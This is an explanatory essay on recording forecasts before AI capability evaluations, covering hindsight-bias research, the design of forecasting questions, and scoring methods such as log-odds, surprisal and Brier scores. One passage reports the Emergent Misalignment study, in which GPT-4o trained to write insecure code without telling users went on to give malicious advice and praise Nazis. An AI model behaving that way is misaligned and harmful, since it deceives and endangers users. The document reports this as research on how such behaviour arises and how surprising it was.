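# Recording Predictions Before AI Capability Evaluations

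## What does a prediction recorded in advance add to an evaluation result?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and others are studies of people working with an AI system. A recorded prediction is a dated forecast that someone writes down before learning the result and does not change afterward. The miss is the gap between the prediction and the result.

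In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group opened a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, including MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The best score any system had reached on MATH by then was 6.9%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it reached 50.3%.

The best system solved about half of the problems, a score that forecasters with money at stake had thought very unlikely. It fell outside their 90% prediction interval, the range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result. Without the recorded forecast, nobody could say how surprising the result was. Steinhardt suspected that AI researchers would have missed by even more, but he could not check because they had registered no predictions. He had only indirect evidence, such as his own written surprise in 2021 that the forecasters expected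 more than 50% by 2025, and his memory of at least one person calling the dataset pointless because it was so far beyond the models of the time.

### Why asking people afterwards does not work

If Steinhardt had asked his colleagues in July 2022 what they had expected, hindsight bias could have distorted their answers. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely after learning of it than one did, or would have, beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in three experiments, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003).

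In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one. Three of the four sentences were false, so real knowledge of history could not explain a general rise in the probabilities. Groups of twenty students gave these average answers about the Gurkha war:

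| Outcome | Probability from students told nothing | Probability from students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made this comparison 24 times, across four events and several classes of students. Every time, students who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than uninformed students did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told the outcome roughly doubled the odds that students gave it. The odds rose by the largest factor for the outcomes that uninformed students thought least likely, and an AI result that nobody expected is that kind of outcome.

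The students also weighed the evidence differently. In the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a second class, students who were told the British had won rated the relevance of this detail at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those told the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their probabilities for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of the uninformed groups. In the third experiment, 94 students estimated how other people who did not know the outcome had answered. For the reported outcome, the estimates of students who had read it were 8.7 points higher than those of students who had not read an outcome. A commentator who says that everyone in the field saw a result coming is making roughly the same kind of estimate.

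A study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth more closely resembles the case of a researcher looking back. Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of various events, such as whether Nixon would meet Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events that they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. Fischhoff worried that this would hinder learning, because someone who underestimates how much past events surprised them has little reason to change the assumptions that led to the surprise.

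Later evidence on the 1975 experiments is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference; when they pooled all comparisons, the effect was 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, also measured depressive symptoms and reported its result in almost the same words as the 2025 study, so the two may use the same data.

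There is better evidence for distorted memory of one's own expectations, which matters more here. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, reproduced this distortion as well as the difference between informed and uninformed groups. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their memories had shifted towards their actual performance by 0.36 standard deviations. People can apparently misremember what they expected even when they feel surprised by the outcome. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recalled expectations moved towards the outcome while their ratings of its foreseeability fell.

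Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). Preregistration may not reduce the bias either. *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, by Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, tested whether scientists who register their plans before a study are less prone to it, and found no link. Among 351 people who presented posters at conferences, the correlation between preregistration and how expected the results seemed afterwards was −.01, according to Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*. This is evidence against preregistration as a cure for the bias, but weaker evidence against recorded forecasts, because a preregistration typically fixes the research question and analysis plan and need not give a probability for each possible result. A dated forecast also remains useful even if its author still feels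 that the result was obvious, because other people can compare the forecast with the result.

### The case for forecasting research results

Social scientists faced the problem of results seeming obvious in hindsight long before AI researchers did. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes how the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld demonstrated it in a 1949 review of research on American soldiers. He listed several findings with a plausible explanation for each, for example that southern soldiers coped better than northerners with the heat of the South Sea islands because they were used to it. He then revealed that the list was false, since southerners had coped no better and the researchers had found the reverse on other points. Readers would also have called the real findings obvious if he had listed those instead.

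In *Predict science to improve science* (2019), the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed that researchers routinely collect forecasts before a study's results exist, and gave three reasons.

One benefit of recording predictions in advance is that they help readers interpret the result. Scientists judge a new result partly by how far it departs from what the field believed, but they usually reconstruct that belief after seeing the result. A set of forecasts records it beforehand. Forecasts can also show that the field's intuitions were sound. In an experiment on 18 ways of motivating people to do a simple task, academic experts predicted the results with high accuracy on average.

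Recording predictions might also weaken journals' bias against null results (findings of no effect). A null result seems uninformative when compared with the usual hypothesis of no effect, but it is informative if most experts had predicted a large one. The same is true in studies of uplift, the improvement in people's performance from access to an AI system. We learn more from a trial in which a chatbot gives novices no measurable help if a panel had forecast substantial help.

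Finally, forecasts can help researchers choose which experiments to run. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt imagine a team with a dozen ideas for recruiting a more diverse police force but only enough participants to test three. The team could use forecasts to drop the ideas least likely to work, or to pick those whose results would be most informative. An AI evaluator with a limited budget could choose among tests in the same way.

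The economists built a website for this purpose, the Social Science Prediction Platform. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, with 53,298 forecasts and results for 66 projects. They also invited forecasts of their own findings in a survey, *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* (2025). Forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments on average, although the average forecast for a project was a good guide to which effects would be larger. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. The MATH forecasters, by contrast, underestimated AI, so no general correction for optimism or caution would have improved both sets of forecasts.

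### Three kinds of prediction

Forecasters of AI answer three kinds of question, and a miss means something different in each.

The MATH question asked for the state of the art at a future date, so a forecaster had to judge how fast the technology would improve, whether any company would work on that benchmark, and whether the company would publish its score. An error in any of these produces a miss. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives an example from a survey on Cybench, a benchmark of professional cybersecurity competition tasks. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62% and the result was 82%. Some respondents had reasoned that companies would hold back high scores because evidence of hacking ability invites scrutiny. Those respondents were partly wrong about corporate behaviour, but the 20-point gap does not distinguish that error from a mistake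 about the models.

Other predictions concern the result of one test that researchers have already designed or started. The tasks and the measure are fixed, so the forecaster only has to predict how a particular system or treatment will perform. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) collected predictions for three field experiments before the results were known. One experiment tested a programme of home visits in Mozambique, and 73 respondents predicted on average that the visits would raise HIV testing by 0.23 standard deviations. If the trial finds something very different, researchers learn that either the respondents misunderstood what home visits do or the trial has a fault. The same holds when an AI developer predicts a new model's score before running the test.

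Someone may already know the answer to a question about an existing system. In the discussion of *AI forecasting two years in*, one forecaster wrote that they withdrew from a benchmark question after learning the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 many months before the public did. A forecast from someone in that position reflects access to information, so it does not belong in the record even if it was made before the score was published.

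The remaining kind of question asks when an AI system will cross some threshold, or whether it will do so by a stated date. Such questions can cover achievements that no benchmark measures, and the answers show how far off people think those achievements are. But these questions can be hard to resolve, meaning to settle under rules fixed in advance. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes its author's January 2026 prediction that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Some months later, after a run of AI proofs, the author decided that the prediction had failed, but on closer inspection found the case more ambiguous.

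Threshold questions also distort any count made before the deadline. If an AI system reaches the threshold early, the question closes at once; otherwise it stays open until the deadline. Questions where the threshold was reached are therefore overrepresented among those closed halfway through, which makes the forecasters look more cautious than they were.

### Forecasters, single misses and blind spots

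Most public forecasts of AI come from online platforms. Metaculus combines its members' probabilities into one aggregate forecast. Hypermind, which hosted the MATH contest, pays forecasters for accuracy. The contest had 60 to 70 participants and a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. Some platforms show participants what others have predicted, as a betting market does through its prices, but the Social Science Prediction Platform hides other people's predictions, which keeps the answers independent.

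Researchers also directly recruit panels of domain experts or of superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts and usually work outside AI. It is not obvious which group to prefer. DellaVigna and Pope (2018) found in *Predicting Experimental Results* that experts as a group forecast better than non-experts, but that the best non-experts, identified by signs such as their effort and their accuracy on other questions, beat the experts.

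A panel also reduces selection bias, because it puts the same question to a whole group, including people who would not have volunteered a prediction. *2025 in AI predictions* collected public predictions about 2025 and found that most overestimated AI progress, but it warned that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to announce it.

One miss proves little about a forecaster. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose stated probabilities match how often events happen, will see about one result in ten fall outside a 90% interval. Repeated misses in one direction are stronger evidence of a blind spot, a false or missing assumption that affects several questions at once. If a forecaster's medians are sound and the questions are independent, five results will all exceed their medians only one time in 32. But AI questions are seldom independent. A single new training method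 can raise scores on five benchmarks together, in which case the five misses are little more evidence of a blind spot than one would be.

Whether forecasts look biased also depends on which questions are grouped together. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation that had commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. The analyst checked where each result fell within the forecast distribution. If forecasters are unbiased, about a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of the distribution. The results for all the questions together did spread evenly, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both the growth of computing power and the number of new research papers. Some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers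 that mostly run scientific simulations, so the errors on computing power may have little to do with AI. The analyst could not find a common cause behind the largest misses. The direction of the errors suggested that something was wrong in the forecasters' assumptions about benchmarks, but identifying the wrong assumption would also require their reasons, which some respondents in the Cybench case had written down.

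## How is a prediction elicited so that it can be scored later?

A forecast can be wrong because the forecaster made a false assumption about AI, but also because the question was ambiguous or the answer form was too restrictive. Organisers can prevent many such errors by fixing what the test will measure, showing forecasters the current score, collecting a probability distribution and written reasons, closing the question, and settling it under the published rules.

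Here is a complete question about a coming test. The benchmark, the model and all the figures are imaginary.

> What percentage of the tasks in Benchmark B, version 2.1, will Model M (the release of 1 March 2027) complete in the evaluator's first full run, which begins on 15 March 2027? The evaluator will use the 200 task files that it archived on 1 February 2027. Model M may use a command line and a Python interpreter but not the internet. It has one attempt at each task and fails any task on which it uses more than $20 of computing. The best earlier model scored 31% on this version under the same rules on 20 January 2027, and 34% when the evaluator ran it again. Please give the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of your forecast. (In your view, there should be a 5% chance that the score will be below your 5th percentile, and so on.) Please also explain in a few sentences what evidence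 you used and what could make the score much higher or lower than your median, and tell us whether you work for the developer or have seen unpublished results for Model M. The question closes at 12:00 UTC on 8 March 2027, and you cannot change your forecast after that. The answer is the score in the evaluator's public report. If the evaluator finds faulty tasks, it will leave them out and calculate the percentage from the rest. If it leaves out more than ten tasks, or publishes no report by 23:59 UTC on 30 April 2027, the question is void. A named person who has made no forecast will decide doubtful cases and publish the reasons.

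### Fixing what the test will measure

The makers of a benchmark may change its tasks while a question is open. The website AI Digest, which ran the 2025 survey with the Cybench question, also asked about OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. According to Epoch AI, an update in July changed most of the tasks, and another 10% of the instructions changed later. A further 10% of the tasks rely on live data from the web. People who answered early in the year therefore forecast the score on a largely different test.

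The same problem affected a question for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. The panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark whose problems change over time. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon scored 33% on one quarter's problems, matching the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. The answer now can't be lower than 33%, even if later problems are harder. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points.

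*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) includes a more careful question about FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. The question covers only the three difficulty tiers in use in April 2025 and relies on the score reported by Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark. If Epoch AI changes the problems, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, will commission a run on the April version. If no score appears in the final year, the institute will consult at least three experts from outside the panel. It may adjust or reject a score if a model has seen the problems in training. But the question sets no limits on tools or spending.

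A dispute about the MATH benchmark shows why a question should state which tools a model may use. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%, well above the 69.6% that had counted as the record on 30 June. One reader found nothing in the text of Steinhardt's Metaculus question that excluded this result. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a comment under a related question had excluded calculators since early 2022, but conceded that the rule might be missing from this one. The rule was sensible, because a model with a calculator can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers, and the people whose scores served as the human comparison had worked without one. But a forecaster who read only the question would not have known about the rule.

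A developer can often raise a score by paying for the model to attempt each problem many times and submit its most common answer. Without a spending limit, forecasters have to guess the budget as well as the model's ability.

The organiser should also specify whose measurement will be used to score the predictions. In AI Digest's survey, the starting score of about 25% on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's test of its o3 model, but the final score came from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%, so forecasters started from a figure that was about six points too high.

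For a study of people, the organiser has to fix the task, the working time and the AI system. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes one of its pilots in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants to one of two models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave them all eight hours to speed up the same model-training script. Anyone forecasting a repeat of this study would need those details and an exact measure, such as the ratio between the two groups' median script running times.

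### Showing a baseline

A baseline gives all forecasters the same starting point, but any error in it can affect every forecast. AI Digest asked forecasters to predict the combined annualised revenue (the current rate extended over a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Its baseline of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. The median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the baseline. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion would have given almost $22 billion. Actual revenue was $30.4 billion, so the outdated OpenAI figure explains only part of why the median was too low.

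AI Digest also changed some baselines after the survey had opened, because the announcement of o3 had raised the best scores. The baseline for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, rose from 55.0% to 71.7%, but some respondents still reasoned from the lower number. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that the organisers later ranked the 138 people who had answered before o3 separately from the 275 who answered after it.

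Simple copying errors happen too. In a LEAP question about employment, the table listed 4.53 million as the 2024 total for a sample of blue-collar occupations, but that was the white-collar total. The correct figure was 4.18 million. The growth rate printed below the table, 2.67%, was right, but anyone who recalculated it from the totals would have got 11%.

Showing forecasters a baseline may skew their predictions, even if the baseline is correct. A participant in the Hypermind contest suspected that displaying current scores had pulled poorly informed forecasters' predictions towards those scores.

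### Collecting a distribution and reasons

A single number cannot show how unlikely the forecaster thought other results were, so organisers ask for a distribution. In the 2021 contest, Hypermind capped the standard deviation on some questions, so forecasters could not make their distributions as wide as they wanted. The forecaster Eli Lifland wrote "Why is the max SD so low???" in his notes on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. He later estimated a 40% chance that, without the cap, his 90% interval would have contained the MMLU result. The cap does not explain his miss on MATH, where he had not reached it. He would probably have given high MATH scores more weight if he could have combined several distributions, but he was still 90% sure that the result would have exceeded his 95th percentile.

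Other surveys collect too little information about unlikely results. AI Digest made 80% intervals optional, and on one benchmark only 149 of 380 respondents gave a valid one. LEAP typically asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which leave half the probability outside the stated range. To draw a full distribution, Murphy and colleagues must assume its shape, especially at the extremes. If a result lands far above someone's 75th percentile, nobody can tell whether that person gave it a 10% or a 0.1% chance. The model question therefore also asks for the 5th and 95th percentiles.

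The form should also show which answers are possible. RE-Bench consists of seven machine learning problems, on which a score of 1 corresponds to a human expert baseline. AI Digest's background notes gave an estimated maximum for each problem, ranging from 1.25 to 2.53, with an average of 1.82. Some people forecast an average score above 1.82. They may have disputed the maximum, but Epoch AI read their reasons and suspected that they had not considered it. A warning on the form would have alerted them to the maximum while still letting them disagree with it.

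Written reasons help an analyst check whether people understood the question. In AI Digest's survey, some respondents might have forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of the annualised rate, which would have made their answers too low. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly used the annualised rate, two clearly used the full-year total, and 22 gave explanations too vague to classify. This is weak evidence that most people read the question correctly. Asking them to state which quantity they were forecasting would have made the evidence stronger. LEAP awards prizes for the best reasons in each survey and keeps the judging criteria secret so that participants cannot tailor their reasons to them.

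### Closing and settling the question

The organiser should close the question before anyone can learn the answer, and give the exact closing time in UTC so that the deadline is unambiguous. The AI Futures Project announced that its 2026 survey would close at the end of 25 January "anywhere on Earth", but comments under the announcement mentioned three different time zones for this deadline, up to 26 hours apart.

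The cut-off date for results can matter much more. The 50.3% score on MATH came out on the last day that counted for the 2022 forecast. If it had come out one day later, the same forecast would have overestimated progress by almost six points instead of underestimating it by almost 38. Questions about the best score at a future date always carry this risk, and it is greatest when scores rise in large jumps. Asking about several dates, as Steinhardt did with one in each year up to 2025, reduces the risk. A question about one scheduled test largely avoids it.

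The organiser also needs a rule for when the measure disappears. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from medium to high, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so the question had no answer. A deadline for corrections is also useful, because results may change after the organiser announces them. Epoch AI first gave 66.3% as the final OSWorld score in its article on the survey and later changed it to 72.6%.

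The person who decides how a question resolves should not gain from the outcome. Lifland, who worked on the AI Digest survey for the AI Futures Project, decided doubtful cases and chose the scoring method. He also took part in the 2025 survey but promised to stay anonymous on the leaderboard. This prevented him from gaining public credit from his own decisions, although not taking part would have been a stronger safeguard.

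### The wording error in LEAP

Some outcomes are hard to measure, so an organiser may settle the question by later asking a panel for its opinion. LEAP did this with three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

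The pseudonymous blogger titotal used an example to show why the probability of rapid progress differs from the probability that a panel will report it. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks "rapid" would be the panel's most common answer with 90% probability if progress were rapid and 20% probability if it were not. The chance that the panel's most common answer is "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

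When forecasters predict the percentage of panellists, their best answer depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the square of the error, they do best by giving the mean of the shares they consider possible, which is about 35% in titotal's example. If the penalty is the size of the error, they do best by giving the median, which is about 20%.

One superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread the question, and titotal thought it likely that many others had too. The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, but the correction cannot show what the respondents meant. A comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the announcement of the panel, records the change.

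The institute defended the design by arguing that it can check a prediction about the panel's vote in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about how fast progress was. It also argued that the panel's collective view is more trustworthy than any individual's. titotal agreed that the question must be one that can be scored, but recommended also asking directly for the probability of each scenario. Otherwise, someone who thinks rapid progress is likely and someone who thinks the panel will vote at random might give the same answer.

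Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. People who expected less had no option that described their view, and the description may have influenced what they considered normal.

### Payment, independence and inside knowledge

Hypermind typically pays forecasters under a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives them the highest expected earnings when they state what they believe. LEAP mostly pays for participation and adds prizes for accuracy. Experts receive about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83, but in the first three surveys the median expert spent only 44 minutes on each and the median superforecaster spent 90, so higher pay evidently does not guarantee more effort. Prizes for accuracy can distort forecasts if only the top few people win, because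 an extreme forecast may be more likely to win than an honest one. A prize for a question about 2040 is probably too distant to motivate many people.

Forecasters should record an answer before they see anyone else's. If they discuss the question first, several people may repeat one person's mistake, and their agreement will look like independent evidence. Discussion can also spread useful facts, so it makes sense to collect forecasts before and after it. A 2022 tournament that included superforecasters and AI experts did this. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, although a system reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering. They gave much higher forecasts in the final stage, when participants could cite that result as a warning.

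The choice of forecasters may matter more than the method of combining their answers. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) used data from a multi-year forecasting competition to compare a prediction market with teams who reported probabilities. The two methods were statistically tied, but small groups of elite forecasters did better than larger groups of less accurate ones.

It is harder to decide how to treat forecasters with inside knowledge. Readers disagreed about whether the participant who already knew GPT-4's score had been right to recuse himself from the MMLU question. One argued that prediction markets should encourage insiders to trade because this makes the forecasts more accurate. Someone replied that employees and testers have a duty to the company that trusted them with the information. Insiders' forecasts also cannot show how surprising a score was given the public evidence.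 The problem also arises outside markets, since LEAP's panel includes technical staff at leading AI companies. Organisers can ask forecasters to declare any inside knowledge, then analyse insiders' answers separately.

### Hiding the real result among invented ones

Researchers can still ask outsiders to predict an experiment's result after it is finished, but the question may reveal it. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Owain Evans and his colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then also gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Anyone asked whether such training would make a model praise Nazis would probably guess that the researchers were asking because it had.

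Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results, with the real findings mixed in among invented ones, and asked how surprising each would be. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans called this a "little survey" and recalled that people had not expected the result, but he gave no figures.

The invented results provide a comparison, because respondents' surprise at the real finding would mean little if they found nearly everything on the list surprising. But a surprise rating is not a probability, and nobody can check a forecast about an experiment that never took place. To make the answers scorable, the researchers could list several possible outcomes for each experiment they actually ran and ask respondents for the probability of each.

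### Asking what each result would imply

People may agree on what an AI system will score and still disagree about what the score means. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey to record such disagreements in advance. They asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate, first unconditionally and then assuming various test results.

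The main question was about "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much computing power, with algorithms that need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, or at least three times as fast.

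Without any condition, the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants assumed that AI systems would do better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. The gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters' median rose.

Both groups thought that a score above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would reveal little, because many of them already expected one by 2027. A result that forecasters consider nearly certain cannot change their forecasts much. One person's answers can also be checked against each other. Someone who gives acceleration an 8% chance overall, but 18% if AI masters month-long projects, can consistently give AI at most a 44% chance of mastering them, because 0.44 × 0.18 is about 0.08. This check does not apply to the pilot's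 medians, which may come from different people.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences for society. The pilot covered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Their written reasons suggest this was because experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence, while superforecasters were divided on this and doubted that such an AI would cause these events.

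METR calls the results only suggestive. The sample was small, the experts were not representative of the field, and some participants seem to have understood the concepts differently. The forecasts will also be difficult to score, because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, and the definition of effective compute relies on the judgement of an expert panel that does not exist.

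Researchers can compare what people expect to conclude from a result with what they conclude once they know it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts about a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The respondents predicted the results and estimated how these would affect the risk from biological threats. They took the survey again after learning the real results.

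## How can the size of a miss be scored?

The simplest way to score a forecast is to subtract it from the result. In the 2021 contest, the best existing MATH score was 6.9%, forecasters expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%, so they missed by 37.6 percentage points. This figure is easy to understand, but it treats a rise from 50% to 51% the same as a rise from 98% to 99%, and it ignores how confident the forecasters were. Other measures account for these things, but the choice of measure can change which of two misses counts as larger, so organisers should choose one before the results arrive.

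In the formulas below, b is the baseline, f is the forecast and y is the result.

### Scoring a single number

The error in percentage points is y − f, which is positive if the forecast was too low. Anyone who averages errors should say whether they kept the signs, because errors of +20 and −20 average to 0 with their signs and 20 without them.

Dividing the actual gain by the predicted gain shows how much faster or slower progress was than expected:

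(y − b) / (f − b)

For MATH this is 43.4 / 5.8, so the score rose 7.5 times as much as predicted. The ratio becomes unstable when the predicted gain is small. If the forecasters had predicted 7.9%, less than five points lower, the ratio would have been 43, and if they had predicted no change, it would have been undefined.

The ratio also depends heavily on the baseline. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses a similar measure, the "pace of progress", to check *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 of the 13 predicted points, or 0.19. That baseline was a published score, but the baseline for how much AI tools speed up AI companies' own software research was an estimate, and the group later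 decided it had been too high. The group now puts the speed-up in late 2025 at about the level it had originally assumed for early 2025. There was almost no gain when measured from the original baseline, although the group believes the speed-up grew considerably during the year. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors gave this revision as the main reason for a very low pace figure of 17%.

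The result of combining several ratios depends on how they are averaged. The group's preferred summaries, which average within categories first, show progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, partly because seven of them concern computing power.

For scores that cannot go below 0 or above 100%, the error in log-odds is often more informative. The odds are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. With f and y written as fractions, the error is:

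ln(y / (1 − y)) − ln(f / (1 − f))

The MATH result has log-odds of 0.01 and the forecast has log-odds of −1.93, so the error is 1.94. This means the odds of solving a problem were about seven times as high as forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts 90% on an imaginary benchmark and the result is 99%. The error is only 9 percentage points, but it is 2.40 in log-odds, which is larger than the MATH error. The forecaster expected the system to fail on one task in ten, and it failed on one in a hundred. That difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether people still need to check the system's work.

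The scale also affects the gain ratio. If the gains on MATH are calculated in log-odds, the actual gain is 3.9 times the predicted gain instead of 7.5 times.

Log-odds exaggerate small differences between scores near 0% or 100%. On a test of 100 tasks, one extra success changes the log-odds by 0.04 if it raises the score from 50% to 51%, but by 0.70 if it raises the score from 98% to 99%. A perfect score has infinite log-odds. A common remedy is to add half a task to both the successes and the failures, but the log-odds of a perfect score then depend on the number of tasks, and are 4.6 on a test of 50 tasks and 6.0 on a test of 200.

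Revenue and time horizons have no upper limit. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate. The natural measure for such quantities is the ratio of the result to the forecast, y / f, or its logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, a forecast of double the result and a forecast of half the result are equally large errors. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, the three companies' revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast of $16 billion, a miss of 0.93 doublings. The survey also asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was 2% and the result was about 0.625%. The forecast was only 1.4 points too high, but it was 3.2 times the result, a larger ratio error than for revenue. Ratios give tiny quantities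 as much weight as large ones, and some respondents may have just picked a round number here.

The last measure for a single number is the time between the date a system was expected to reach a level and the date one did. The 2021 forecasters expected a MATH score of just over 50% in mid-2025, and a system reached it up to three years early. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI was worth that much in October, four months late. Errors in time are easy to understand, and they allow forecasts about benchmarks to be compared with forecasts about money. But they are large wherever the forecast curve is nearly flat. If someone expects a benchmark score to rise by one point a year, a one-point miss is an error of a whole year. The size of an error can also stay unknown for a long time, because it can't be measured until a system reaches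 the level. At the end of 2025 the best SWE-bench Verified score was 80.9%, so the 85% predicted in *AI 2027* was known only to be at least six months late. Leaving such cases out of an average makes optimistic forecasters look more accurate than they were.

### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

When a forecaster gives a probability p to something that then happens, the surprisal is:

−log₂(p)

Surprisal is measured in bits. Correctly guessing a coin toss has a surprisal of one bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in its 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The surprisal was 5.4 bits for the superforecasters,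 slightly more than for five heads in a row, and 3.5 bits for the experts.

The difference of 1.9 bits means that the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the other group gave it. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should now favour the experts' forecast by 3.7 to 1, though one event provides little evidence. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace this use of the logarithm as a "weight of evidence" to the statistician I. J. Good.

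The logarithmic score is the same measure, usually with the natural logarithm instead of base 2. If the event does not happen, the formula uses the probability that it would not happen. A forecaster who gave 0% to what happened receives an infinite penalty, which is minus infinity on the scale in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, where higher is better.

The Brier score avoids infinite penalties. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

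(p − o)²

Here o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. (Some organisations add up the squares for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.) For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84. Because the penalty cannot exceed 1, very low probabilities all get nearly the same score when the event happens. A forecast of 1% scores 0.980 and one of 0.1% scores 0.998, although the second is ten times lower. In bits, the two penalties are 6.6 and 10.0.

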